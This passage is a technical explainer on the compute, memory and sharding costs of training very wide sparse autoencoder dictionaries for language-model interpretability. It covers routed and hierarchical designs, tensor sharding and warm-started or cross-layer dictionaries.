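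Kurochkin and colleagues tested KronSAE at widths from 16,384 to 65,536 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. They could cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. In another test, KronSAE explained slightly more variance than plain TopK at equal sparsity, but combining it with JumpReLU lowered explained variance by about two percentage points. KronSAE also worked inside a Switch SAE with eight experts, mostly without further loss, so the two methods' reductions in computation can multiply.

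The disadvantage is that latents in a head can no longer detect patterns independently. One base direction in a trained KronSAE responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. An extension for regional terms picked out the compass directions, and one for spiritual concepts picked out the spiritual ideas. Both combinations were easy to interpret, and on average KronSAE's finished latents scored better in automated tests than TopK's. But the same base combined with an extension for specific names gave a latent for steroids and hormones, a meaning that neither part suggests. Larger values of r and s save more computation but make each direction serve more latents, and nobody has tested whether rare concepts still get accurate detectors.

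A dictionary can also save computation by needing fewer latents. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) let latents take negative values, so that one latent can represent both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". On Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, 16,384 signed latents reconstructed about as well as 32,768 ordinary ones, and far fewer were dead. But in a blinded check, the positive and negative sides of a latent rarely had recognisably opposite meanings. The dictionary may be smaller because single latents combine unrelated concepts, which would make it harder to interpret.

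### Opening specific latents under a general one

A hierarchical dictionary uses its general latents as the router. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each general latent, or parent, a small dictionary of children. A parent for dogs might have children for corgis and greyhounds. The encoder scores all parents, keeps the k highest-scoring ones, and scores only their children. For each active parent, it projects the activation into a space of 4 or 8 dimensions, scores the children there and keeps the highest-scoring one.

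If the Llama dictionary had 65,536 parents with 16 children each, it would have 1,048,576 children. Scoring the parents would take 0.54 GFLOPs per token, and scoring the children of 64 active parents would add less than 1%. The total is about one-sixteenth of the compute needed to score every child. With four-dimensional projections, the number of weights would also fall from 8.6 billion to about 2.7 billion, because each child direction would need only four numbers of its own. However, all of a parent's children would have to share the same four dimensions.

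The tests used 1 billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A hierarchical dictionary with 64 children per parent matched a larger ordinary dictionary with a quarter of the computation. Part of the gain may come from weaker sparsity, since the hierarchical dictionary activated 32 parents and up to 32 children, while the ordinary dictionary activated only 32 latents. The hierarchical dictionaries also showed less feature absorption and used more similar sets of latents for translations of the same sentence, which suggests less duplication between languages.

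To discourage redundancy, Muchane and colleagues penalise overlap between each parent's encoder direction and every other parent's decoder direction, but at this scale the penalty would cancel much of the saving. Computing it directly for 65,536 parents and a batch of 4,096 tokens takes 8.6 GFLOPs per token, as much as scoring a million latents. The penalty helped prevent dead latents, but they do not consider it essential, so a larger run could use AuxK instead.

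*Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a version in which children read the whole activation instead of a small projection. In the Llama example, this version would add only about 8 million FLOPs per token for scoring, since few parents are active, but it would bring the number of weights back above 8.6 billion.

Both versions can miss a concept if its parent is not among the k highest-scoring parents, just as a router can send a token to an expert that lacks the right latent. Even when the parent is active, the hierarchy may not make sense. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a supposed child that was active only when its parent had a low, spurious value, on texts unrelated to the parent's concept. Such a child may still represent something useful, but a researcher who trusted the hierarchy would misinterpret it.

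### Results at a million latents

There are no published results for any of these designs with millions of latents on a large language model. The table shows how much computation each design needs for scoring with the Llama dictionary, alongside the widths used in the tests.

| Design | Scoring per token | Width in tests | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, all latents scored | 8.6 GFLOPs | 16 million | GPT-4 |
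| Switch SAE, 1 of 64 experts | 0.13 GFLOPs | 196,608 | GPT-2 small; Gemma 2 2B at 65,536 |
| Scale SAE, 2 of 64 experts | 0.27 GFLOPs | 24,576 | GPT-2 small |
| KronSAE, 4 × 4 heads | 4.3 GFLOPs | 65,536 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma 2 2B |
| Hierarchical, 16 children per parent | 0.54 GFLOPs | about 262,000 children | Gemma 2 2B |

The hierarchical design may have come closest to millions of latents, since Muchane and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 children per parent, and 16,000 such parents would have about a million children. But those children are confined to small subspaces, and Gemma 2 2B is a small model. For Switch SAEs, the narrowing gap at equal width suggests that routing will work better in wider dictionaries, but nobody has checked whether it still finds rare concepts.

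A few experts can provide most of the savings when the program generates activations during training. The language model and the full encoder together take about 16.6 GFLOPs per token. Eight experts would reduce this total to 9.1, and 64 experts would reduce it only to 8.1, because the language model's computation stays the same. Going from 8 experts to 64 therefore cuts the total by only about another tenth, while it makes each expert narrower and probably increases duplication. More experts make more sense when the activations are already on disk and the dictionary accounts for nearly all the remaining arithmetic.

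## How is a dictionary split across many accelerators?

Routing reduces how many latents a program scores, but memory still has to hold every weight. With 32-bit weights and a large batch, training the Llama dictionary takes about 412 GB of memory, more than five times the capacity of an 80 GB H100. Engineers can store fewer numbers, use fewer bits for each, or divide the dictionary among several accelerators, which must then exchange data at every step.

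### What memory has to hold

Ordinary 32-bit training keeps four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient and Adam's two running averages. Each takes 4 bytes, so the total is

16 bytes × 8.6 billion weights ≈ 137 GB

Gao and colleagues also kept a moving average of the weights over recent steps, which let them use slightly higher learning rates. For the Llama dictionary, storing this average would take another 34 GB.

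Pre-activations take even more space when the batch is large. With 131,072 tokens per batch and 2 bytes per score, they need

131,072 × 1,048,576 × 2 bytes ≈ 275 GB

The activations take only 1 GB. A batch of 4,096 tokens would reduce the pre-activations to 8.6 GB. A program can also keep the large batch but process it as 32 chunks of 4,096 tokens, one after another, adding up their gradients before running Adam once. The update is the same apart from rounding, but memory holds the pre-activations of only one chunk at a time. The training program in *Cross-Layer TopK* uses four chunks of 8,192 tokens. Drawing on the experience of several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025) that very small chunks leave a GPU underused.

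Chunking does not reduce the 137 GB, but smaller number formats do:

| What the program stores | Bytes per weight | Llama dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in 32 bits | 16 | 137 GB |
| Weights and gradients in 16 bits, Adam's averages in 32 | 12 | 103 GB |
| The same, without Adam's average of the gradient | 8 | 69 GB |
| Weights and gradients in 16 bits, both averages in 8 | 6 | 52 GB |

Lower precision can make training unstable. Lindsey and colleagues found that 16-bit weights worked well, but only with Adam's averages in 32 bits and with stochastic rounding. An update is often smaller than the gap between neighbouring 16-bit values, so ordinary rounding would discard it every time. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. In some cases they could store Adam's averages in 8 bits. They also had some success without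 the average of the gradient, though they were still evaluating this. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a large project, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Google's Gemma 3 models with a setting that makes this average equal to the latest gradient, so it doesn't need to be stored.

At 6 bytes per weight, the Llama dictionary would fit on one H100 along with one chunk's pre-activations and the lower half of the language model. But generating the activations and training on them would take about four days on that GPU, even with sparse kernels and a steady 400 trillion FLOPs per second. Using several GPUs therefore saves time as well as memory.

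Narrower dictionaries don't need to be split. *Your LLM, Your Style* trained each of its 131,072-latent dictionaries on a single GPU, in batches of 2,048 tokens. At 16 bytes per weight, a dictionary of that size for Llama-3.1-8B takes 17 GB of memory, and the pre-activations add about 0.5 GB.

### Splitting the batch or splitting the latents

Suppose an engineer wants to train a dictionary with eight latents, d = 2 and k = 2 on two devices, A and B. The dictionary has 32 weights, not counting b.

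Under data parallelism, each device holds all eight latents and processes half of the batch. The devices compute their gradients independently, then exchange and average the gradients for all 32 weights so that both copies of the dictionary receive the same update. This halves the time spent on arithmetic, but each device still needs memory for the whole dictionary. The 137 GB Llama dictionary would not fit on an H100 however many devices shared the batch.

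Under tensor sharding, device A holds latents 1 to 4 and device B holds latents 5 to 8. Both receive every token and process it in five steps:

1. **Scoring:** Each device scores its own latents. A gets 0.5, 3, −1 and 2, and B gets 1, 0, 2.5 and −2. The devices exchange nothing.
2. **Finding the global top k:** Each device sends its two highest scores, which are 3 and 2 from A and 2.5 and 1 from B. The second-highest of these four is 2.5, so that is the cutoff. A keeps latent 2 and drops latent 4, while B keeps latent 7.
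3. **Decoding:** A multiplies the decoder direction of latent 2, which is (1, 1), by 3 and gets (3, 3). B multiplies the decoder direction of latent 7, which is (0, 2), by 2.5 and gets (0, 5).
4. **Summing:** The devices exchange these partial reconstructions and add them, which gives (3, 8).
5. **Updating:** If the activation was (4, 7), both devices can now compute the same error. Each uses it to calculate gradients for its own latents and updates them. The devices exchange only a small contribution to the gradient of b.

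*Cross-Layer TopK* finds the cutoff in the same way. The result is exact because any latent in the global top k must also be in the top k on its own device.

The two methods send very different amounts of data. For the Llama dictionary on eight devices, with batches of 131,072 tokens, the exchanges contain:

| Method | What the devices exchange | Numbers per step |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | 8.6 billion |
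| Tensor sharding | Activations, if each device generates its own | 537 million |
| Tensor sharding | Candidate scores for the top k | 67 million |
| Tensor sharding | Partial reconstructions | 537 million |

For a dictionary with n latents, data parallelism exchanges 2 × n × d numbers regardless of batch size. With a batch of B tokens, tensor sharding exchanges about 2 × B × d numbers, plus the candidate scores, so it sends less data when B is clearly smaller than n.

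Lieberum and colleagues reached the same conclusion in practice. They write that exchanging full gradients requires a lot of communication, while tensor sharding requires minimal communication because of the dictionary's architecture. In a language model, tensor sharding also requires communication during the backward pass, to pass gradients to earlier layers. A dictionary doesn't need this step because it has no earlier layers to train.

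### How many devices can share the latents?

Adding devices gives each one fewer latents to score, but each must still receive every activation and help sum every reconstruction. Beyond some number of devices, communication takes longer than arithmetic.

With R devices, scoring one token takes 2 × (n/R) × d FLOPs on each. Each device also receives about 3 × d numbers per token: d for the activation and 2 × d for the sum, because a standard sum first collects the parts and then redistributes the result. In 16-bit format this is 6 × d bytes. At 400 trillion FLOPs per second and 400 gigabits per second, the times are equal when

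n/R ≈ 24,000

The vector size d and the batch size cancel out. A device that holds fewer than about 24,000 latents spends more time communicating than scoring. The Llama dictionary reaches this point when split across about 44 devices. Links between GPUs in the same server are much faster, so the limit mainly affects dictionaries spread over several servers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that large dictionaries for several layers soon outgrow a server with eight GPUs, and that slow links between servers can severely slow training.

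The search for the global top k also scales badly with the number of devices. If each device sends 64 candidates, eight devices produce 512 scores per token, far fewer than the 4,096 numbers in a reconstruction. With 512 devices, the total would be 32,768 scores, eight times the number in a reconstruction.

Another layout divides the encoder by latent, as before, but divides the decoder by vector entry, so the devices don't have to sum their reconstructions. In the small example, device A would hold the first entry of all eight decoder directions and device B would hold the second. After the search for the top k, the devices share the positions and values of the active latents, which are latent 2 with value 3 and latent 7 with value 2.5. Device A then calculates the first entry of the reconstruction, 3 × 1 + 2.5 × 0 = 3, and device B calculates the second, 3 × 1 + 2.5 × 2 = 8.

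For the Llama dictionary, the positions and values of the 64 active latents take about 400 bytes per token, while a reconstruction takes 8,192 bytes. The backward pass needs another small exchange to sum the gradients of these latents. TopK suits the layout because every token produces the same amount of data, whereas JumpReLU produces messages of varying size.

*Cross-Layer TopK* reports a test on 128 GPUs with a dictionary that wrote to several layers. Changing the layout reduced communication from 0.224 to 0.101 seconds per step and the whole step from 1.025 to 0.552 seconds, even though the program still used dense multiplication. A dictionary for one layer would probably gain less, because it has only one reconstruction per token to sum.

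### The GPT-4 dictionary

To train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, Gao and colleagues combined data parallelism with tensor sharding and split the dictionary 512 ways, into parts of roughly 32,000 latents. OpenAI has not published the size of those activations. If they were as small as Llama's, the weights, gradients and Adam's averages would take about 2.2 TB in 32-bit format, and the pre-activations for 131,072 tokens another 4.4 TB. A 512-way split would reduce the total to about 13 GB per device.

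To reduce the communication needed to find the top k, they limited the number of candidates from each device with a capacity factor of 2. The term comes from mixture-of-experts models, where a factor of 2 normally means that a device can handle at most twice its average load. If eight devices share the Llama dictionary, each holds 8 of the 64 highest-scoring latents on average, so it would send 16 candidates instead of 64. The search is no longer exact, because a device that holds more than 16 of the top 64 has to leave some out. If the latents were distributed at random, this would affect about one token in 70, and usually only one latent would be missing. Such losses could be more common if latents for related concepts end up on the same device. Gao and colleagues believe the exchange could be more efficient, but only with changes to NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs.

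Pipeline parallelism, another common way to divide a large network, gives each device a few consecutive layers and passes batches from one device to the next. This can keep many devices busy when a language model has dozens of layers. A dictionary has only an encoder and a decoder, too few layers to split across many devices this way.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) stores a fraction of every layer on each device. Each device collects a layer's full weights from the others just before using them, then discards them. This saves memory in a deep network because each layer is a small part of the whole, and the device can fetch the next layer while it computes the current one. In a dictionary, the encoder alone contains half the weights. With 16 million latents and activations the size of Llama's, every device would need room for a 137 GB encoder in 16-bit format, and it would have no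 earlier layer to compute while it waited. Gao and colleagues call both methods inapplicable. The shallow network also limits how much communication they can overlap with computation, although overlapping some transfers helped a little.

They report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower at the largest sizes than theirs with all its improvements combined. Sparse kernels reduce the arithmetic at most sixfold, so if the gap is really tenfold, the rest must come from better communication, fused kernels and lower memory traffic.

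### Why large batches help

Larger batches mean fewer Adam updates and, under data parallelism, fewer gradient exchanges between devices. Training on 8 billion tokens takes about 61,000 steps with batches of 131,072 tokens and nearly 2 million with batches of 4,096. Over all those steps, the gradients of the Llama dictionary would total about 2 petabytes with the larger batches and 67 petabytes with the smaller ones.

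Small batches also give each device little work. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes training transcoders, dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, on 32 H200 GPUs with a total batch of 4,096 tokens. An even split would give each GPU only 128 tokens.

Larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of tokens, which could make training less effective. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small and found that dictionaries trained to convergence reached nearly the same error at different batch sizes, provided the other settings suited the batch size. Batch size mattered substantially when computation was limited, so a team that plans to stop well before convergence should test a large batch before relying on it.

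### Llama Scope and Gemma Scope

He and colleagues put a complete copy of Llama-3.1-8B on every GPU and use tensor sharding to split the dictionary across all the GPUs. Each GPU fills its own buffer with activations. At each step, every GPU draws a small batch from its buffer, and the GPUs combine these into one large batch for the dictionary. They chose this arrangement because generating activations is slow but needs relatively little memory, while each dictionary training step is fast but the dictionary and its gradients need a great deal of memory.

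This would work for the running example on eight H100s. Each GPU would hold 17 GB of weights, gradients and Adam's averages, 16 GB for the language model, and 34 GB of pre-activations for a batch of 131,072 tokens. That would leave about 13 GB for the buffer and everything else. Chunking would free most of the pre-activations' memory.

Lieberum and colleagues read activations from disk, so their choice depended on a different bottleneck, the time needed to copy activations from the server's memory to the accelerators. Under tensor sharding, every accelerator needs the whole batch, whereas under data parallelism each needs only its share. For dictionaries of 16,000 latents, the training step was so short that copying took longer, so they used as much data parallelism as possible. For all wider dictionaries, they used as much tensor sharding as possible, because each accelerator then applies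 its part of the weights to more tokens and spends less time loading weights from memory.

Gemma Scope recommends using just enough data parallelism to make copying slightly faster than the training step. Most of its dictionaries were trained on eight TPUv3 chips, and many of the widest on 4 or 16 newer TPUv5p chips. Some of these had 1,048,576 latents and were trained on 16 billion tokens, covering three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These are among the closest published matches to the running example. With 131,000 latents, the eight TPUv3 chips ran at about half of their theoretical maximum speed. JumpReLU also made the work easier to divide, because the devices do not need to search for a global top k.

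McDougall and colleagues kept this arrangement for the single-layer dictionaries of Gemma Scope 2, including those with a million latents, and trained in batches of 4,096 tokens. For dictionaries that cover several layers, they split the decoder across many devices and used as little data parallelism as possible, to avoid exchanging the gradients of so many weights.

### Open libraries and their speeds

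Several open libraries can now train sharded dictionaries. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present one in *CLT-Forge* for dictionaries that span several layers. They found that tensor sharding used far less memory per GPU than data parallelism and also ran faster. Like Gao and colleagues, they consider FSDP a poor fit, and they say that it runs out of memory at larger sizes. According to their survey, a library by Tigges also splits dictionaries by latent, while others still rely on data parallelism and handle only small models such as GPT-2.

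OpenMOSS, the group behind Llama Scope, has published its training code, but in 2025 it warned in the instructions that some of the code's parallel modes were not working.

Published training times are hard to compare. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports two dictionaries trained with the OpenSAE framework on the same 80 GB of text, each with 64 latents per activation dimension. The dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B took 29 hours on four A100s, or 116 GPU-hours. The dictionary for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 44 hours on eight A100s, or 352 GPU-hours, even though that language model is slightly smaller.

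In theory, eight H100s could generate the activations for the Llama dictionary and train it on 8 billion tokens in about 12 hours, assuming sparse kernels, 400 trillion FLOPs per second on every GPU and negligible communication time. The main test by Draye and colleagues suggests real runs can be much slower. Their dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B also has 1,048,576 latents, spread over 16 layers, but it has about 20 billion weights because most latents write to several layers. Training it on only 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or about 4,900 tokens per second. Even if the program had computed every latent densely throughout, each GPU would have averaged only about 75 trillion FLOPs per second, less than a fifth of the assumed rate.

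## How much is saved by starting from an already trained dictionary?

Teams that want dictionaries for many layers, widths or versions of a model usually train each one from random weights. A warm start begins instead from a trained dictionary, such as one for a neighbouring layer, a narrower one for the same layer, or one for the base version of a chat model. A team can also avoid some runs by training one dictionary on a group of layers. Published savings range from about half the computation to more than 99% of the training tokens. These figures often exclude the computation used to train the source dictionary or come from comparisons between dictionaries of unequal quality.

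### Reusing a neighbouring layer's dictionary

Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, and later layers receive the sum. If a layer adds a vector a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the stream's direction turns by less than 6 degrees. Ten such additions, all at right angles to one another, turn it by about 18 degrees. A latent trained at one layer should therefore still detect its concept a few layers later. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found that many latents pass from one layer to the next, while others combine earlier ones or become more specialised. The argument is weaker for attention and feedforward outputs, because these are the vectors that each layer adds, and one layer's addition need not resemble the next one's.

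To reuse a dictionary, the program copies its weights, rescales the new layer's activations to the average size the dictionary was trained on, and continues training. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that dictionaries transfer both to later layers and to earlier ones, though reconstruction got worse as the distance between the layers grew. When a dictionary moves to a later layer, the new training run probably has to add latents for whatever that layer has just computed. A dictionary moved to an earlier layer probably starts with latents for concepts that have not been computed yet, and some of these may die.

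The possible saving is large for a model with many layers. If each warm start needed a tenth of the usual tokens, training 32 dictionaries of equal width would take as much compute as training 4.1 from scratch. But training could not begin on each dictionary until its neighbour was finished. Starting in the middle of the model and working outwards would roughly halve the wait. Starting every layer from the same trained dictionary would nearly remove it, but would give distant layers a worse starting point.

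### One dictionary for a group of layers

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes a single dictionary for all of a model's layers, which treats each layer's activation as a separate training example. Ghilardi and colleagues group only similar layers:

1. They run the model on 10 million tokens and measure the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers, on a scale where 1 means opposite directions.
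2. They treat each layer as its own group, then repeatedly merge the two groups whose most dissimilar layers are closest.
3. For each possible number of groups, they take the largest distance within each group and average these values. They choose the smallest number of groups that keeps the average below 0.2, or 36 degrees.
4. They train one dictionary per group, and take each activation from a randomly chosen layer in that group.

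The last layer needs its own dictionary because its reconstruction errors follow a different pattern. For the other layers, training one dictionary per group instead of one per layer reduces the computation from A + L × T to A + G × T, where A is the computation for generating activations, T is that for training one dictionary, L is the number of layers and G is the number of groups.

The tests used three small Pythia models, with 1 billion training tokens for each dictionary. Grouping saved 43% to 54% of the computation, but the grouped dictionaries explained about 1.5 percentage points less of the variance than dictionaries of the same width trained on single layers.

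Ghilardi and colleagues also compared the groups with narrower single-layer dictionaries that took the same total computation. The loss columns show how much the language model's prediction loss rose when reconstructions replaced its activations.

| Model | Groups | Unexplained variance, grouped | Unexplained variance, narrow | Rise in loss, grouped | Rise in loss, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
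| Pythia-160M | 6 | 10.8% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 9 | 13.8% | 14.6% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 18.2% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 8.1% |

Grouping does better on both measures in all three models. Interpolating between the narrow and full-width single-layer dictionaries suggests that grouping saves roughly 15% to 30% of the training computation at equal reconstruction error, and roughly 35% to 50% at equal effect on the language model's predictions.

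An earlier version of the work, *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups* by Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024), reported a speedup of up to six times. By the later paper's compute formula, a sixfold saving on Pythia-160M would require nearly all layers to share a single dictionary, the arrangement with the worst reconstruction.

The widest of these dictionaries had 32,768 latents, so the results may not hold for dictionaries with a million. Grouping also spreads the training examples across layers. Suppose a three-layer group trains on 8 billion tokens, and a concept occurs once in a billion. Training then includes about eight examples of the concept if all three layers represent it, but fewer than three if only one does.

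### Widening a narrow dictionary

The Llama dictionary of 1,048,576 latents could start from one with 524,288, for example by splitting every latent in two. The program replaces each latent with two copies whose encoder directions are half as long. If the original had the value 6 on some token, each copy has the value 3, and together they contribute as much as the original did. The program adds a little random noise to each copy, because identical copies would receive identical gradients and never separate. Under TopK, each pair of copies takes up two places among the active latents, so k has to double at first and then fall gradually to its final value.

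Splitting existing latents suits concepts that a wider dictionary would divide anyway, as happened with San Francisco in dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. It does little for concepts that the narrow dictionary lacks. Llama Scope, for example, reports a latent for Brexit in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, while the closest match in the narrower dictionaries represented historical movements in general.

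To add missing concepts, the program can find activations that the narrow dictionary reconstructs badly and point new latents along the error, x − x̂. Bricken and colleagues used a similar procedure, called resampling, to replace dead latents. Ranking activations by squared error would favour a few tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text, so the program should exclude these tokens or divide each error by the size of the activation.

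Adding latents late in training can also cause oversized updates. Adam divides its running average of the gradient by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for this during the first steps. If the program adds latents without resetting the step count, their averages get almost no correction, so with the usual settings their first update is about 3 times the normal size. With Gemma Scope's settings, where the average of the gradient is just the latest gradient, it is about 32 times the normal size. Resetting both averages and the step count, then raising the learning rate gradually, avoids these jumps.

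Widening a trained dictionary saves computation only if the two training runs together take less than training the wider dictionary from scratch. When computation grows as n^1.65, training the 524,288-latent dictionary to convergence takes 32% as much computation as training the wider one from scratch, so the second run must take less than 68% for the team to save anything. If the team needs both widths anyway, any reduction in the second run is a saving.

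Gemma Scope 2 provides indirect evidence that trained latents can be recombined in a larger dictionary. McDougall and colleagues built dictionaries spanning several layers, including crosscoders, from single-layer ones. Joining the single-layer dictionaries directly produced several latents for the same concept, so they went through the layers in order and, each time they chose a latent, marked off the most similar one in each later layer. They also started with many active latents and lowered the number over 50,000 steps. This shortened training, but they don't say by how much.

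### From a base model to its chat version

Developers make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which was trained on general text, to follow instructions. This fine-tuning often changes the residual stream so little that the base model's dictionary still works on the chat model. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Mistral-7B and the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The researchers trained one dictionary on each base model and another on each chat model, and briefly fine-tuned the base dictionaries on chat-model activations. The table shows how each dictionary performed on the chat model.

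| Language model | Dictionary | Active latents | Explained variance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat, from scratch | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Base, unchanged | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Base, fine-tuned on 5 million tokens | 86 | 65.4% | 0.11 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat, from scratch | 28 | 76.2% | 0.43 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base, unchanged | 46 | below zero | 0.70 |
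| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base, fine-tuned on 2.5 million tokens | 28 | 74.2% | 0.39 |

The Mistral dictionary trained from scratch used 800 million tokens, 160 times as many as the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version comes close, but it explains 4 points less variance and adds more loss. This may be partly because it uses fewer latents per token. The Qwen comparison is at equal sparsity, and its results are mixed.

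A few unusually large activations caused much of the unchanged base dictionaries' error. They occurred on about 0.2% of tokens, mainly start-of-text markers and line breaks. Without them, the dictionaries explained 60.9% of the variance on Mistral's chat model and 59.2% on Qwen's.

Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B. Even with the large activations excluded, the dictionary trained on the base model added 6.99 to the chat model's loss, compared with 0.06 for the one trained on the chat model. Fine-tuning had changed this model's weights unusually heavily, so a team should check how much the weights have changed before reusing a dictionary.

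Tests on newer models found little harm from reusing base dictionaries unchanged. He and colleagues applied their residual-stream dictionaries to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 4,000 chat histories, and found a clear decline only at the last layer. At layer 15, a dictionary of about 131,000 latents added 0.090 to the loss of the instruct model, compared with 0.162 for the base model. They attribute the smaller increase to the chat tasks being less sensitive to errors, so it does not mean the dictionary fits the instruct model better. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports an added loss of 0.886 for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 0.863 for the base version, on the same kind of text. Neither test included a dictionary trained on the chat model, so we can't tell from them how much quality is lost by reusing a base dictionary.

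The training text may matter more than the version of the language model. On the Mistral chat model's answers to about 50 instructions, the dictionary trained on that model's activations explained 54.4% of the variance, compared with 69.2% on general text. The base model's dictionary explained 49.7% on the same answers, 4.7 points less than the chat model's dictionary.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven models, six of them base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, because these are closer to the models people use. McDougall and colleagues started from dictionaries trained on base models and fine-tuned them on responses that Gemma 3 generated to real users' prompts. They say this sped up convergence and made the base and fine-tuned dictionaries easier to compare.

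### Which latents does a short fine-tune change?

Five million tokens contain few examples of most concepts. In the Llama dictionary, the average latent would be active on about 300 of those tokens, and a latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would be active on about five. Fine-tuning would therefore adjust the common latents but barely change the rare ones. This is harmless unless the language model now represents the rare concepts differently, in which case their latents would be outdated and hard to detect from the average error.

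The language model's loss is also a weak test of whether the latents have adapted. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) changed the training objective for the last 25 million tokens to also penalize changes in the language model's predictions. This removed 20% to 50% of the loss added by the dictionary's reconstructions. Other small corrections, including simple linear adapters, gave similar gains, and combining them helped little more. Karvonen concludes that they probably fix the same, easily corrected error. Results on other measures of the latents' quality were mixed. A warm-started dictionary could therefore reach a low loss while its latents still suit the old model or layer.

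The decoder directions of Gemma Scope 2's warm-started dictionaries were also still similar to the initial ones at the end of training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations, but training may also have settled on the adequate solution nearest its starting point. Comparing these dictionaries with several trained from scratch on the same activations would help separate the two explanations. Several are needed because dictionaries trained from different random starting weights differ in many of their latents.

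Some researchers deliberately leave the dictionary unchanged. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes applying the same Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning it separately on four tasks. Any change in the latents' activity then comes from the language model. But a fixed dictionary cannot gain a latent for a concept that the model learns during fine-tuning, so a team may want to keep the old dictionary and also train an updated one.

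Released dictionaries may need adjusting before training resumes. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, used a constant to standardise activations during training, then folded it into the finished weights so that users could apply the dictionaries to raw activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes undoing this step before fine-tuning, without knowing the constant. An engineer can estimate the constant from the average squared size of a sample of activations. Without the correction, the original learning rate and sparsity penalty may no longer suit the dictionary.

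### Counting the source and the running time

The 160-fold saving on Mistral doesn't count the tokens used to train the base dictionary. A team that wanted only a chat dictionary would train on 805 million tokens in total, slightly more than the 800 million needed from scratch. For dictionaries covering the base model and ten later versions, the total would be 850 million tokens instead of 8.8 billion, assuming each update took 5 million. Warm starts are therefore worthwhile when a model changes often or when someone else has already published the base dictionary.

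Fine-tuning reduces training time by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of tokens. Kissane and colleagues used batches of 256 tokens for fine-tuning and 4,096 for the original training, so fine-tuning took about 20,000 steps, a tenth as many as training from scratch. The number of steps matters for the Llama dictionary because Adam updates 8.6 billion weights at every step. With sparse kernels and the speeds assumed earlier, the encoder and optimiser would take about 25 minutes for the fine-tuning and 8.7 hours for 800 million tokens from scratch, about 21 times as long. Larger batches would shorten the fine-tuning further, but would leave fewer updates to adapt the weights.

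When a dictionary moves from a smaller model to a larger one, the saving also depends on whether the smaller model's dictionary has already been trained. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learn one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) from the larger model's activations to the smaller model's, and another map back. They then fold both maps into the smaller model's dictionary to get one for the larger model. Starting from this dictionary can halve the compute needed for the training run on the larger model. But if the smaller model's activations have half as many entries, training its dictionary at the same width on the same number of tokens takes half as much compute as training the larger model's from scratch, so counting that run would cancel the saving.

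Large activations can also distort comparisons between layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the error of published Gemma Scope dictionaries on all tokens and on content tokens only. At layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, the unexplained variance is about 6% higher on content tokens than on all tokens. At layer 12 it is 25% higher, rising from 24.5% to 30.5% for one dictionary of 16,000 latents. A dictionary moved from layer 6 to layer 12 could therefore appear to fit its new layer better than it does, unless the evaluation leaves out the same kinds of tokens at both layers.

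## How much more do dictionaries that span several layers cost?

Warm starts reduce the compute needed to train each layer's dictionary, but a 32-layer model still needs 32 dictionaries, and many of their latents represent the same concepts. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) reduce this repetition by letting one latent cover several layers. Each latent needs separate weights for every layer it reads from or writes to, so these dictionaries are much larger than single-layer ones with the same number of latents.

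### Why one latent per concept is useful

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) illustrates the repetition with three concepts. Two are present in the residual stream at five consecutive layers. The model combines them into a third, which is present at the last three of those layers. Separate dictionaries for each layer would need 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 latents, and most of the connections between them would only show that a concept had persisted from one layer to the next. A dictionary that spans the layers would need three latents.

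A concept may also take several layers to compute. Because layers share the residual stream, two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, each producing part of the same concept. A dictionary trained on one layer's output can learn only from the part that layer produces.

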